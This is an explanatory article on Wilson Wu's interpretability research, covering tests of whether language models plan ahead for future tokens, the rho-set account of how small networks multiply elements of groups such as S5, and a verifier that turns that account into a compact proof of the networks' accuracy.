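# Wilson Wu's research on verifying explanations of neural networks

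## Who Wilson Wu is, and the problem of checking an explanation

Wilson Wu is a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation that does theoretical work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. He works in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers study a trained neural network's weights and internal activations to work out what it computes. Much of his work concerns how to check whether an explanation of a network is correct. In 2024 he and three co-authors studied a kind of network that two earlier teams had explained in different ways. They proposed an explanation that combined the two, and tested it by turning it into a mathematical guarantee of the networks' accuracy.

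### Career

Wu published his 2024 papers from the University of Colorado Boulder. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) lists him in the mathematics department there. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) gives the same university e-mail address for him, so both papers are by the same Wu.

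He did part of the second project as a fellow in the ML Alignment and Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which pairs new researchers with mentors for twelve weeks in Berkeley, California. MATS credits the resulting paper to three of its fellows: Wu, Louis Jaburi and Jacob Drori. The fourth author, Jason Gross, advised. The Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on risks from AI and other technologies, gave Wu a grant, and the research group Timaeus supplied some of the computing. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Jaburi started the project and Drori made several of the observations behind the new explanation, while Wu led the engineering, ran most of the experiments, built the accuracy proofs and proved most of the theorems. Wu has set out his views almost entirely in joint papers, so the statement helps identify his own work.

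He continued to work with Timaeus. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) develops a way of tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data; three of Wu's four co-authors list Timaeus as an affiliation, while Wu lists Boulder. By May 2026 he had moved to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where he was one of four joint first authors of *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). ARC's website lists him as one of its five full-time researchers. He also mentors at MATS, whose profile of him mentions earlier work on compact proofs and on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different weight settings behave alike.

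### Do language models plan ahead?

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes internal numbers, called hidden states, and uses them to assign a probability to every possible next token. The computation at later positions can also use the hidden states from earlier ones. Other researchers had already found that a hidden state contains information about tokens several places ahead. Wu and colleagues asked why it would, given that the model is scored at each position only on its prediction of the next token.

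They named two possible reasons. Under "pre-caching", the model computes things at one position that are useless there but help at later positions. Under "breadcrumbs", the computations that are best for the present token also happen to help at later positions, so helping them doesn't make the model any worse at the present one.

The training signal can be used to distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs. Training lowers the total loss, a sum ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ of penalties for bad predictions at each of n positions. The computation at position i affects both ℓᵢ and every later ℓⱼ, because position j uses results computed at position i. Only the effects on later losses can reward pre-caching. Wu and colleagues removed these effects from the training signal, a scheme they called myopic training, and measured how much worse the resulting models predicted than ordinary ones. A large difference, or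 "myopia gap", suggests pre-caching, while a small one suggests breadcrumbs.

To test whether transformers (the standard architecture of language models) pre-cache when a task demands it, they built a task that does. A two-layer transformer received a sequence of random numbers x, and the right answer at each position was either the current number or, with probability p, the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a single layer, but it is easy to compute one at each position and store it to be added up later. The ordinary models did this. After the first layer, their hidden state contained the sine of the current number, which was no help with the current answer. With the loss divided by p, ordinary models scored between 0.003 and 0.096, while myopic ones scored between 0.97 and 1.26, the last being the score of a model that always outputs zero.

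The results were different on real text. Wu and his co-authors trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 4.6 million short passages. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28, the myopic model 3.40, and a third version that could not read earlier positions 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context, even though its training did not reward preparing for later tokens. They also trained a model solely to predict the next token, but let it read the ordinary model's stored states. Its loss was 3.26, which means that the ordinary model gave up almost no next-token performance to prepare for later tokens.

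Across the Pythia family, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching became more important as model size increased, and Wu and colleagues judged it no longer negligible in the largest models. This is weaker evidence than the GPT-2 result because the Pythia runs started from models that had already been through ordinary training. Part of the gap may come from having to unlearn the effects of that training, and larger models may have more to unlearn.

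Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, returned to the question using Gemma 2, a Google language model. They split its hidden states into separate features, removed each one in turn, and measured the ratio of the disturbance in later predictions to that in the very next one. They classed features with a high ratio as pre-cached. They then fitted a linear predictor of tokens further ahead and checked which features it used. The pre-cached features contributed less than the others, which Rofin and his colleagues call "strong evidence for the breadcrumbs hypothesis".

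It is evidence only about the ability to read off future tokens. The same researchers also trained tiny models on children's stories, where myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, a far bigger gap than GPT-2's. Wu and colleagues had defined the breadcrumbs hypothesis by a small myopia gap, so the story models count against it. The two results are compatible if most of what a model stores for later use isn't a forecast of the coming words. There is some sign of this in Gemma 2, where amplifying the pre-cached features led to more code and punctuation in the output.

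### Small networks and groups

The language experiments show how a change in training affects a model's predictions, but they do not explain the computation step by step. For that, Wu turned to much smaller networks, where a complete explanation is a reasonable goal.

Such a network takes two inputs, x and y, and has one layer of hidden units. Each unit i has a learned number for every possible x and another for every possible y. It adds the two and applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Every possible answer z then receives a score, its logit, from a weighted sum of the units' outputs:

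logit(z) = b(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) · ReLU[lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y)]

Here lᵢ and rᵢ are the unit's numbers for the two inputs, uᵢ(z) is its weight for the answer z, and b(z) is a constant. The network's answer is the z with the largest logit. A researcher can print out every weight in this formula and still not know why these numbers give right answers.

The network's task is to multiply in a group. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set. The operation must be associative, with an identity element that changes nothing and an inverse for every element that undoes it. The main example in Wu's work is S5, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where multiplying means doing one rearrangement after another. The order matters. Swapping the first two places of ABCDE and then the second and third gives BCADE, but doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CABDE.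 The network learns to fill in the full multiplication table of S5, which has 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries.

In 2023 Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded that networks of this kind represent group elements as matrices and multiply those matrices. In 2024 Stander and colleagues studied the same architecture and task, and concluded that the networks work with cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides a group. Both teams had found real regularities in the weights, but it was unclear which account of the algorithm was right. Stander and colleagues had tried causal interventions, in which the researcher alters part of the computation and observes the effect on the output, and the results fitted their account. But when Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, the results went in the same direction, so the interventions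 were weak evidence for that account.

### Proofs as a measure of understanding

The alternative Wu adopted came from Jason Gross, who had worked on software verification before turning to interpretability. During his doctorate, Gross was on a team that verified encryption code for the web protocol HTTPS. He told Daniel Filan in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* that the programme began as an attempt to prove things about neural networks and became a way of grading explanations of them.

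A proof here has two parts. One is a program that reads a network's weights and returns a minimum accuracy, such as 95%. The other is a mathematical argument that, for any weights, the true accuracy is at least that high. The length of the proof is roughly the time the program takes to run, not counting the time a researcher spends studying the network beforehand.

Anyone can produce such a proof without understanding the network. Running the network on every input and counting the right answers gives an exact bound, but takes a lot of computation. A bound of 0% takes no computation, because accuracy can't be lower than that. Between these extremes, if a network is always right, running it on half the inputs certifies 50% accuracy. A good explanation should lead to a better bound than this method gives for the same amount of computation. If the explanation compresses what the network does,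 it should allow a shorter proof, and if it is faithful to the network, the bound should be close to the true accuracy.

Running every input also quickly becomes impractical as the inputs get longer. Gross gave Filan the example of a network that finds the largest of several numbers. He said that checking every input takes about a minute and a half for four numbers, but for twenty it would take roughly as much computation as training GPT-4.

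### The max-of-K study

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried the idea on that task in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy over all 16.8 million inputs. Each model put more weight on larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for every step up, and copied the number with the most weight. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies, which used this explanation of the mechanism to different degrees, and ran them on all the models.

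Checking every input took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. A much shorter proof used only the model's division into separate pathways and the fact that the order of the inputs hardly matters. If a model of this type answers correctly on certain simplified sequences, each with at most three distinct numbers, it must also answer correctly on the fuller sequences they represent. Checking the simplified sequences took about 2²⁵ operations and guaranteed 95.3% accuracy on average. Shortening the proof further required using the whole explanation and grouping together all numbers well below the maximum, assuming the worst about each group. This took about 2²¹ operations and lowered the guarantee to 70.2%. Without one algebraic step, which splits a quantity into its average and a small remainder before taking the worst case, the guarantee fell to 34.9%.

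So understanding did make shorter proofs possible, but their bounds were less tight. Faithfulness also affected the bound at a fixed proof length. Some proofs replaced the table of weights that governs attention with a simplified version built from a single pattern, and the closer a model's real table was to that pattern, the tighter its bound. The relation was loose, accounting for only about 41% of the variation between models even in the clearest case.

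An obstacle they call compounding structureless noise stopped them from going further. The attention table is a product of four matrices, each consisting of a strong, intelligible part and a small remainder that looks random. In the actual network the remainders hardly matter, but a proof has to establish that, and multiplying everything out would take the computation that a short proof is meant to avoid. Their only option that took little computation was to assume that the remainders combine in the most harmful way possible. The resulting error estimate was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which left the proof with no useful guarantee. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. They suggest that it may be necessary to replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens, an approach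 already proposed by researchers at ARC, which funded the study.

Wu's contribution to the programme is the group-operations paper; he is not an author of the max-of-K paper. The group-operations paper applied the method to a case that was harder in at least one respect. The max-of-K models had no ReLU layer, and Gross told Filan that such non-linear parts seem to be the hardest to compress. In the group networks, the ReLU layer combines the two inputs, and there were already two published explanations of it to evaluate.

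## How networks learn to multiply group elements

A network trained on S5 has three lists of 120 weights for each hidden unit: l for the first input, r for the second and u for the answer. It also adds a constant, called the bias, to each answer's logit. For the October 2024 preprint of *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues trained 100 such networks. Each had 128 hidden units and learned from a random sample of the multiplication table that was 40% of the table's size. A full explanation would describe the pattern in the three lists and show why it gives the right answer the largest logit.

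### Two earlier explanations

A representation of a group assigns a square matrix ρ(g) to every element g, so that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the elements: ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy). One representation of S5 turns each rearrangement into a 5 × 5 matrix that shuffles the coordinates of a vector. It splits into two parts because shuffling never changes the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). One part is the direction of that vector, and the other is the four-dimensional space of vectors whose coordinates add up to zero. The representation on this four-dimensional space doesn't split any further, so it is an irreducible representation, or irrep, called the standard irrep. S5 has seven irreps. Another is the sign irrep, which assigns +1 to a rearrangement made of an even number of swaps and −1 to one made of an odd number.

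Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network converts x and y into ρ(x) and ρ(y), and that its hidden layer multiplies these to get ρ(xy). The network then scores each answer z by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(xyz⁻¹). The trace is largest when this matrix is the identity, so z = xy scores highest. In their main S5 network, the traces of the standard and sign irreps accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the logits, and no other irrep contributed. The tables of weights also supported this explanation. Each could have contained 120 independent patterns but had only 17, matching the 16 entries of the standard irrep's 4 × 4 matrix plus the single entry of the sign irrep.

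The explanation is weakest on multiplication, because Chughtai and colleagues did not show how ReLU units multiply matrices. They did show that each list of a single unit's weights is a weighted sum of the matrix entries of one irrep, a property that Wu and colleagues call irrep sparsity. For a four-dimensional irrep, this leaves sixteen coefficients per list unexplained.

The rival explanation uses cosets. The rearrangements that leave object 5 in place form a subgroup of 24 elements. Multiplying this subgroup by a fixed rearrangement gives a coset, and there are five cosets of 24 elements each. Depending on the side of the multiplication, a coset contains either all the rearrangements that send object 5 to a given place or all those that send a given object to place 5.

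Stander and colleagues, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), found that a unit's l is nearly constant on the cosets of one subgroup, and its r on the cosets of a closely related one. The two numbers add up to about zero exactly when the product xy lies in a set X, such as the rearrangements that send object 2 to place 4. The unit is therefore active only when the product lies outside X. Because its output weights u are smaller on X than elsewhere, it then raises the answers outside X relative to those inside. Many such units, each with its own X, can eliminate all the wrong answers.

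Wu and colleagues pointed out that this description leaves most of the weights unspecified. Many choices of l and r add up to zero on X, and some also come close to zero for products outside X, where the unit is supposed to be active. The output weights only have to be smaller on X, by any amount and in any pattern. The description omits the bias, which is large in the trained networks. Wu and his co-authors proved that elimination gives perfect accuracy under extra conditions, including a zero bias and equal output weights everywhere outside X, but the trained networks are far from meeting these conditions.

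### Rho-sets

The new explanation depends on which weighted sums of matrix entries the units use. To find these sums, Wu and colleagues fitted a matrix of coefficients to each of a unit's three lists, with A for l, B for r and C for u. C was nearly proportional to the product BA. Each matrix also had rank one, so two vectors determine all sixteen of its entries. One of these vectors was almost the same for every unit that used a given irrep. The other vectors fell into tight clusters, and the irrep's matrices mapped the cluster centres onto one another.

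Wu and his coauthors call a set of vectors a rho-set if an irrep's matrices only permute them. For the standard irrep of S5, the smallest rho-set has five vectors. Each vector bᵢ has 4/5 in position i and −1/5 in the other positions, so b₁ = (4/5, −1/5, −1/5, −1/5, −1/5). The vectors are evenly spaced on a sphere in four dimensions, and a rearrangement that sends object 2 to place 4 sends b₂ to b₄. Drori had pushed for studying the coefficient matrices and predicted that the clusters would form a rho-set. He also noticed that a unit's two cluster vectors vary independently, so every possible pair occurs.

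Up to scaling, the weights of a unit are

l(x) = b · ρ(x)a
r(y) = −a · ρ(y)b′
u(z) = −b · ρ(z)b′

Here b and b′ are two members of the rho-set, possibly the same one, and a is the vector that all the units share. There is one unit for each pair (b, b′), or several that together do the work of one, so a rho-set of five vectors needs at least 25. Adding up their contributions gives the score for an answer:

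score(z) = −Σ [b · ρ(z)b′] · ReLU[b · ρ(x)a − a · ρ(y)b′], summed over all pairs b, b′

A change of variables simplifies this. Let c = ρ(x⁻¹)b and c′ = ρ(y)b′. The matrices only permute the rho-set, so as b and b′ run through all its members, c and c′ do too, in a different order. Nothing is lost by summing over c and c′ instead:

score(z) = −Σ [c · ρ(s)c′] · ReLU[a · (c − c′)], where s = x⁻¹zy⁻¹

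The ReLU no longer contains the inputs, and the score depends only on s. Since z = xsy, s is the rearrangement one would have to insert between x and y to get z. The right answer is z = xy, for which s is the identity. Wu and colleagues call such a function bi-equivariant, meaning that changing x or y permutes the scores among the answers without altering their values. Therefore, if the circuit is right for one pair of inputs, it is right for all 14,400. The networks learn this symmetry in training; the architecture does not enforce it. The argument requires every pair to be present and a to be the same in every term.

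### A worked example

For the five vectors above, the sum is simple enough to do by hand. The product bᵢ · bⱼ is 4/5 when i = j and −1/5 otherwise. The coordinates of a add up to zero, so a · bᵢ is just aᵢ, the i-th coordinate of a. Substituting these gives

score(z) = (1/5) Σᵢ,ⱼ ReLU(aᵢ − aⱼ) − Σᵢ ReLU(aₛ₍ᵢ₎ − aᵢ)

where s(i) is the place to which s sends object i. The first sum is the same for every answer. The second is a penalty, which is zero only if no aₛ₍ᵢ₎ is larger than aᵢ. But s merely reshuffles the coordinates and leaves their total unchanged, so if none of them goes up, none can go down either. When all five coordinates are different, only the identity achieves this, and the right answer wins.

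Take a = (2, 1, 0, −1, −2). The first sum comes to 20, so the right answer scores 4.

| Extra rearrangement s | Penalty | Score | Trace of ρ(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (right answer) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Swap objects 1 and 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Swap objects 1 and 5 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Reverse all five | 6 | −2 | 0 |

The correct answer's score exceeds the next-highest score by the smallest gap between any two coordinates of a. If two coordinates were equal, swapping the corresponding objects would give a wrong answer with the same score as the correct one.

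The last column shows where the rho-set account differs from that of Chughtai and colleagues. The trace of ρ(s) in the standard irrep is one less than the number of objects that s leaves in place, so on their account all ten swaps should score the same. In the rho-set circuit, the score depends on which objects are swapped. The two accounts are still closely related, because the circuit's score is an inner product between ρ(s) and a fixed matrix built from a and the rho-set, and it would equal the trace if that matrix were the identity.

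The formula also explains an odd result in the coset work. Stander and colleagues had replaced the ReLU in trained networks with the absolute value, and the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. ReLU(t) equals t/2 + |t|/2, and the t/2 terms cancel in the double sum, leaving the |t|/2 terms. Switching to the absolute value therefore roughly doubles every score, so the ranking stays the same but the network assigns more probability to answers that are already right.

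Wu and colleagues proved that the correct answer gets the highest score in the standard irrep of any symmetric group, for any choice of a. They have not proved this for irreps in general.

The sign irrep has a cheaper circuit. Writing sgn for the sign, two hidden units and the bias compute

sgn(z) − sgn(z) · ReLU[sgn(x) − sgn(y)] − sgn(z) · ReLU[sgn(y) − sgn(x)]

If x and y have the same sign, both ReLU terms are zero and the result is sgn(z). If their signs differ, one of the terms equals 2 and the result is −sgn(z). So the result is +1 when z has the same sign as the product xy, and −1 otherwise. This alone only narrows 120 possible answers to 60, but it does explain the bias, which supplies the first sgn(z) and has no role in the coset account.

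### How the two accounts fit together

Rho-sets specify the weights that the coset account left open, and that account's sets X follow directly from those weights. The sum inside a unit's ReLU is zero when ρ(x⁻¹)b = ρ(y)b′, that is, when xy sends b′ to b. For b = b₄ and b′ = b₂, X is the set of products xy that send object 2 to place 4. The output weight is −4/5 on X and +1/5 outside it.

Wu and colleagues also proved an exact relation between the two single-unit properties. They call a function on the group a projected rho-set if it has the form a · ρ(g)b, where b belongs to a rho-set and some element other than the identity leaves b unchanged. A function is a projected rho-set exactly when it is both irrep-sparse and constant on the cosets of some subgroup. A projected rho-set is constant on cosets because the elements that leave b unchanged form a subgroup, and ρ(g)b is constant on that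 subgroup's cosets. Conversely, a function that is constant on cosets can be treated as a function on the set of cosets, which the group permutes. This permutation action splits into irreps, and irrep sparsity restricts the function to one of them. Projecting the cosets into this irrep gives the rho-set.

Neither irrep sparsity nor constancy on cosets is enough alone. The trace of the standard irrep is irrep-sparse, but it reaches its maximum only at the identity, so it can't be constant on cosets. A function that equals 1 when object 2 goes to place 4, and 0 otherwise, is constant on cosets but mixes two irreps, because its average isn't zero. Stander and colleagues had tried to derive irrep sparsity from constancy on cosets. Their lemma limits which irreps can occur, but it always allows a constant part, which the trained units don't have.

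For a single list of weights, then, the rho-set description adds nothing logically to the two older observations combined. What is new is its account of how a unit's three lists relate to each other and how the units relate to one another, namely the shared a, the matching output weights and the complete set of pairs.

Rho-set size also explains a puzzle in the data of Chughtai and colleagues. S5 has a second four-dimensional irrep, the sign-standard, which is the standard irrep with the matrices of all odd rearrangements multiplied by −1. Networks learn it much less often than the standard irrep. Because of the extra minus signs, its rho-set must also contain the negatives of the five vectors, which makes ten. A complete circuit then needs at least 100 hidden units instead of 25, and Wu's networks have only 128. One of the five-dimensional irreps has a rho-set of only six vectors, and networks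 learn it more often than the sign-standard. Across the irreps of S5, the smaller an irrep's smallest rho-set, the more often networks learn it. This pattern fits existing data, but there is no proof that training favours circuits with fewer units.

In the preprint's abstract, Wu and colleagues wrote that their new account "unifies" the earlier explanations. For the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025, they changed the title to *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* and wrote only of "a step towards unifying" them. The weaker wording fits the results better, because all the networks they examined had both single-unit properties, but the complete circuit describes only about half of the networks.

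A later LessWrong forum post, *How a network learns a finite group*, tested the two older accounts against each other again. Its author, new to interpretability, trained transformers on two groups of 104 elements whose irreps have identical traces. A simple classifier could often identify the product's coset from a network's internal state, but it did no better than a classifier given only the irreps that the network used. This result is expected if units are both irrep-sparse and constant on cosets. It is weak evidence against the coset account, because the test covered only normal subgroups, whose left and right cosets coincide. The subgroup in the S5 example, the rearrangements that leave one object in place, is not normal.

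### What later theory proves about training

Wu and his co-authors described trained networks but did not prove that training produces them. Two theoretical papers from 2026 partly address this, both for networks with simpler activation functions than the ReLU.

Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, studied networks that multiply a sequence of group elements, which extends the two-element task discussed so far. They proved that, in networks whose weights start close to zero, inactive hidden units line up with a single irrep before becoming active. If the units then stay aligned, as they approximately did in experiments, the network learns the irreps one at a time. In an appendix, they write that Wu and his co-authors unified the irrep and coset accounts, a stronger claim than Wu and his co-authors make in the published version of their paper. Marchetti,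 Kunin and colleagues add that the rank-one matrices in their own construction are "essentially" equivalent to rho-sets.

That equivalence is loose, because a rank-one matrix gives a function of the form a · ρ(g)b but places no restriction on b. A typical vector in the four-dimensional space has 120 different images under the matrices of S5, one for each group element, so the function has no coset structure. The vectors in Wu's networks have as few as five images, which is why 25 units are enough. Marchetti and colleagues prove that 768 units suffice for a four-dimensional irrep, although their construction uses a different activation function and has to reproduce its target exactly. They built the rank-one solution by hand to show that one exists, but did not prove that training finds it.

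He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a result of that kind in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*. Their networks take two inputs, square the sum inside each unit instead of applying a ReLU, and train on the full multiplication table of any finite group. The proof tracks each unit's weights as training increases an energy function, and shows that from a random start they avoid all the undesirable resting points with probability one. Every unit ends up with a single irrep (together with its complex conjugate, where that is a different irrep) and rank-one coefficient matrices, with the output matrix proportional to the product of the two input matrices. Wu and his co-authors had found these same single-unit regularities by fitting.

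The theorem treats each unit separately and uses an approximation to the loss that is accurate while the network's outputs are small. It doesn't prove that the vectors gather into a small rho-set, that all units share the same a, or that every pair is present. The argument that the network gives the right answer on S5 requires all three. He and colleagues prove perfect accuracy only for Abelian groups, in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter, and rely on experiments for the rest.

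The two papers also disagree about which irreps networks favor. Marchetti and colleagues derive a rule under which a network with the usual input encoding learns low-dimensional irreps first, though the effect is slight for sequences of two. He and colleagues found that more units learn high-dimensional irreps, because random starting weights already contain more of them. The difference probably comes from the starting conditions, since one analysis assumes weights near zero and the other keeps them at a fixed size. Neither rule distinguishes between the two four-dimensional irreps of S5, but the unit counts do, with 25 for one and 100 for the other.

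## Turning the explanation into a proof of accuracy

The rho-set formulas are exact only for idealised weights. A trained network's weights are close to the ideal ones, but small errors across 128 hidden units could still add up to a wrong answer for some inputs. Wu and colleagues wanted to prove that this does not happen for most inputs, using less computation than running the network on every input pair.

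They wrote a program, called a verifier, that takes the network's weights θ, the group G and an explanation π in a fixed format. It returns a number V(θ, G, π) that must satisfy

V(θ, G, π) ≤ α(θ) for every possible π,

where α(θ) is the network's true accuracy over all pairs of inputs. This is the soundness condition. Without it, π could just state that the accuracy is 100%, and the verifier would repeat the claim. Under the condition, a false explanation can weaken the bound but can't make it wrong.

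For the rho-set verifier, π labels each hidden unit with an irrep, a rho-set, two vectors from that set, the vector a and a coefficient for the unit's size. Software finds these labels by fitting the weights and clustering the resulting vectors. The clustering is fragile, so Wu and colleagues ran it several times for each network and kept the labels that gave the highest bound. This selection is harmless because the verifier is sound, which means all the bounds are valid.

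### The four steps

The verifier first builds an idealised network from π. To do this, it checks that the irrep's matrices permute the claimed rho-set, that a is the same for every unit in a circuit, and that the units' coefficients match. It then computes weights that follow the rho-set formulas exactly.

Next it finds the idealised network's margin M, the amount by which the right answer's logit exceeds the highest wrong one. In the third step it computes an upper limit L(x, y) on how far the real network's errors could reduce that margin. Write f for the real network's logits and f̃ for the idealised ones. For any wrong answer z,

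f(xy) − f(z) = [f̃(xy) − f̃(z)] − [f̃(xy) − f(xy)] − [f(z) − f̃(z)] ≥ M − L(x, y)

The first bracket is at least M, and L(x, y) is at least as large as the other two together, so the real network must give the right answer whenever M is greater than L(x, y). The last step is to count the pairs that meet this condition, and their share of all pairs is the guaranteed accuracy.

In the worked example for the standard irrep, the right answer scored 4 and the best wrong answer 3, so M was 1. If every logit of a real network is within 0.4 of its idealised value, the right answer scores at least 3.6 and the wrong ones at most 3.4, so the verifier can count the pair as correct. If the errors could be as large as 0.6, the verifier can't count the pair, even if the network answers correctly.

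The proof is only useful if these steps take less computation than brute force. Running a network with m hidden units on one pair takes on the order of m|G| operations, where |G| is the number of group elements, because every unit contributes to every logit. There are |G|² pairs, so brute force takes on the order of m|G|³ operations. Computing the margin and the distance pair by pair would take just as long.

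The idealised network has an exact symmetry, bi-equivariance, so the margin M is the same for all 14,400 pairs, and a single forward pass (one run of the network) is enough to find it.

The real network is only approximately symmetric, so the verifier still has to look at each pair of inputs to bound the distance. It saves work by treating the pairs and the answers separately instead of combining every pair with every answer. Part of the distance comes from errors in the output weights. For an answer z, this part is the sum over hidden units of the error in each unit's output weight times the unit's activity. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum can't exceed the length of the vector of errors times the length of the vector of activities. The verifier finds the longest error vector among all the answers once, and computes the length of the activity vector once for each pair. It bounds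 the part that comes from errors in the hidden units' activity in the same way, and adds the largest error in the bias.

The total is then on the order of m|G|² basic operations. For S5 with 128 hidden units, that is about 1.8 million instead of 221 million, ignoring constant factors. The faster calculation gives a looser bound, because the inequality allows for errors that line up with the activity in the most harmful way, which real errors rarely do.

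### Results on S5 and two other groups

Wu and colleagues ran the verifier on 100 networks trained on S5. It took 0.75 seconds on average, while brute force took 2.20 seconds and found a mean accuracy of 100%. The verifier guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, and its mean bound across all 100 was 50.4%. In 0.75 seconds, brute force could check about a third of the pairs and so guarantee about 34% accuracy. The verifier's bound is well above that baseline for networks that fit the explanation and below it for the rest.

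Roughly half the networks had bounds near 100%, and the other half had bounds of 0%. This is partly because pairs are counted against a single margin. If the distance L(x, y) varies little from pair to pair, nearly all the pairs pass or nearly all fail. But when Wu and his co-authors inspected the networks with poor bounds, they found that many of them did depart from the explanation, in one of two ways.

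In some networks, the vector a was not constant across units, which breaks the symmetry argument. These networks had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had reached a poor solution. Their vectors still all lay in a two-dimensional plane, and the rho-set account doesn't explain why.

Other networks lacked some of the pairs (b, b′), so the double sum was incomplete. Wu and colleagues speculate that such a network approximates the full sum from some of its terms, much as a few rectangles can approximate the area under a curve. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues had found networks doing this for modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face.

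The remaining 55 networks showed neither deviation, and their mean bound was 91.7%. Since the overall mean was 50.4%, the 45 deviating networks must have averaged about zero. About ten of the 55 must also have had bounds below 95%, for reasons no one identified. When Wu and his co-authors replaced the weights of the 55 with their idealised versions, the loss fell every time, so whatever the explanation leaves out of these networks was making them slightly worse.

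Wu and colleagues built a second verifier from the coset account, but the accuracy it could guarantee was 0% in every experiment. It averaged each unit's input weights over the cosets and assumed the worst case for everything the account doesn't specify. The resulting idealised networks had a positive margin, but the real networks could differ from them by far more than that margin. The verifier would also have had to treat the bias as error, so the researchers trained separate networks without one for this test, and the result was still 0%. Both verifiers take on the order of m|G|² operations, so the coset verifier's weaker result isn't due to using less computation.

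The explanation fitted other groups less well. One of the two deviations appeared in 48% of networks on S4 (the 24 rearrangements of four objects) and 78% of networks on A5 (the 60 even rearrangements of five objects). Missing pairs were much more common in both than in S5, and using 256 hidden units for A5 made no significant difference. The verifier still produced useful bounds for some networks on each group.

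An attempt to bound the loss instead of the accuracy failed even for S5. Loss depends on how much probability a network gives the right answer, so the proofs guarantee correct answers without usefully bounding the network's confidence in them.

### Comparison with causal interventions

Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' causal interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are the identity alone and the group itself, so a coset algorithm has no cosets to use. The table gives the mean accuracy over 128 runs in each case, with the S5 figures taken from Stander and colleagues.

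| Change to the network | Addition modulo 53 | S5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.55% | 99.99% |
| Exchange the two inputs' weights | 3.85% | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of the first input's weights | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both inputs' weights | 99.69% | 100% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 99.88% | 100% |
| Add random noise with mean 0 and variance 1 | 76.90% | 97.8% |

Every change moved accuracy in the same direction for both groups. Swapping the two inputs' weights, for instance, ruins the network even where the order of addition doesn't matter, because the network has learned different weights for each. An intervention can refute an explanation that predicts the wrong outcome, but it supports an explanation only to the extent that rival explanations predict a different outcome.

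Interventions also don't measure how much an explanation simplifies. Gross made this point to Filan about causal scrubbing, a test in which researchers randomise whatever an explanation treats as irrelevant and check that the network's behaviour persists. An explanation consisting of the entire network passes perfectly, but a proof based on it would take no less computation than brute force. Gross nonetheless thought well of causal scrubbing, and said that a probabilistic version of compact proofs would look a lot like it.

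### Tight and vacuous bounds as evidence

Wu and colleagues regard a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation, but a vacuous bound as only weak evidence against one. Someone has to translate the explanation into a verifier informally, and the translation can be poor even if the explanation is good. They concede that their coset verifier may have made needlessly harsh assumptions, so its 0% bound does not refute the coset account. The rho-set account also implies that the units are constant on cosets, so the coset account must be at least partly right.

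A failed proof can still be informative. Gross told Filan that whenever he got stuck shortening a proof, he would look harder and find something he hadn't understood. In the modular addition networks, the bounds stayed loose because the researchers didn't know why the rectangles approximated the area so well.

A tight bound proves the network's accuracy. It is also good evidence that the weights have the rho-set structure, because the real network must be close to a network that has it exactly. But it doesn't test the argument for why the right answer scores highest, because the verifier finds M by running the idealised network. That argument is proved separately for the standard irrep, but for irreps without such a proof, a tight bound confirms that the circuit works without explaining why.

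### Objections and replies

The rho-set account leaves about half the networks unexplained. Wu and colleagues accept this as a limitation of the account but count it in favour of compact proofs, because the failed proofs exposed the gap in understanding. This seems right, though a failed proof doesn't always lead to the cause. About ten networks have weak bounds but no known deviation.

The speed-up is also modest. Based on operation counts, it should be a factor of |G|, which is 120, but it was measured at about three. Operation counts ignore constant factors, and fixed overheads probably matter a lot in runs this short. Gross told Filan that essentially all of the computation in the group proof goes into the error terms, which take the equivalent of several forward passes, while checking the idealised network takes almost no computation. Since the times also exclude the search for labels,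 nobody would use the verifier to save time on S5. Its running time is useful as a measure of how much the explanation compresses the computation.

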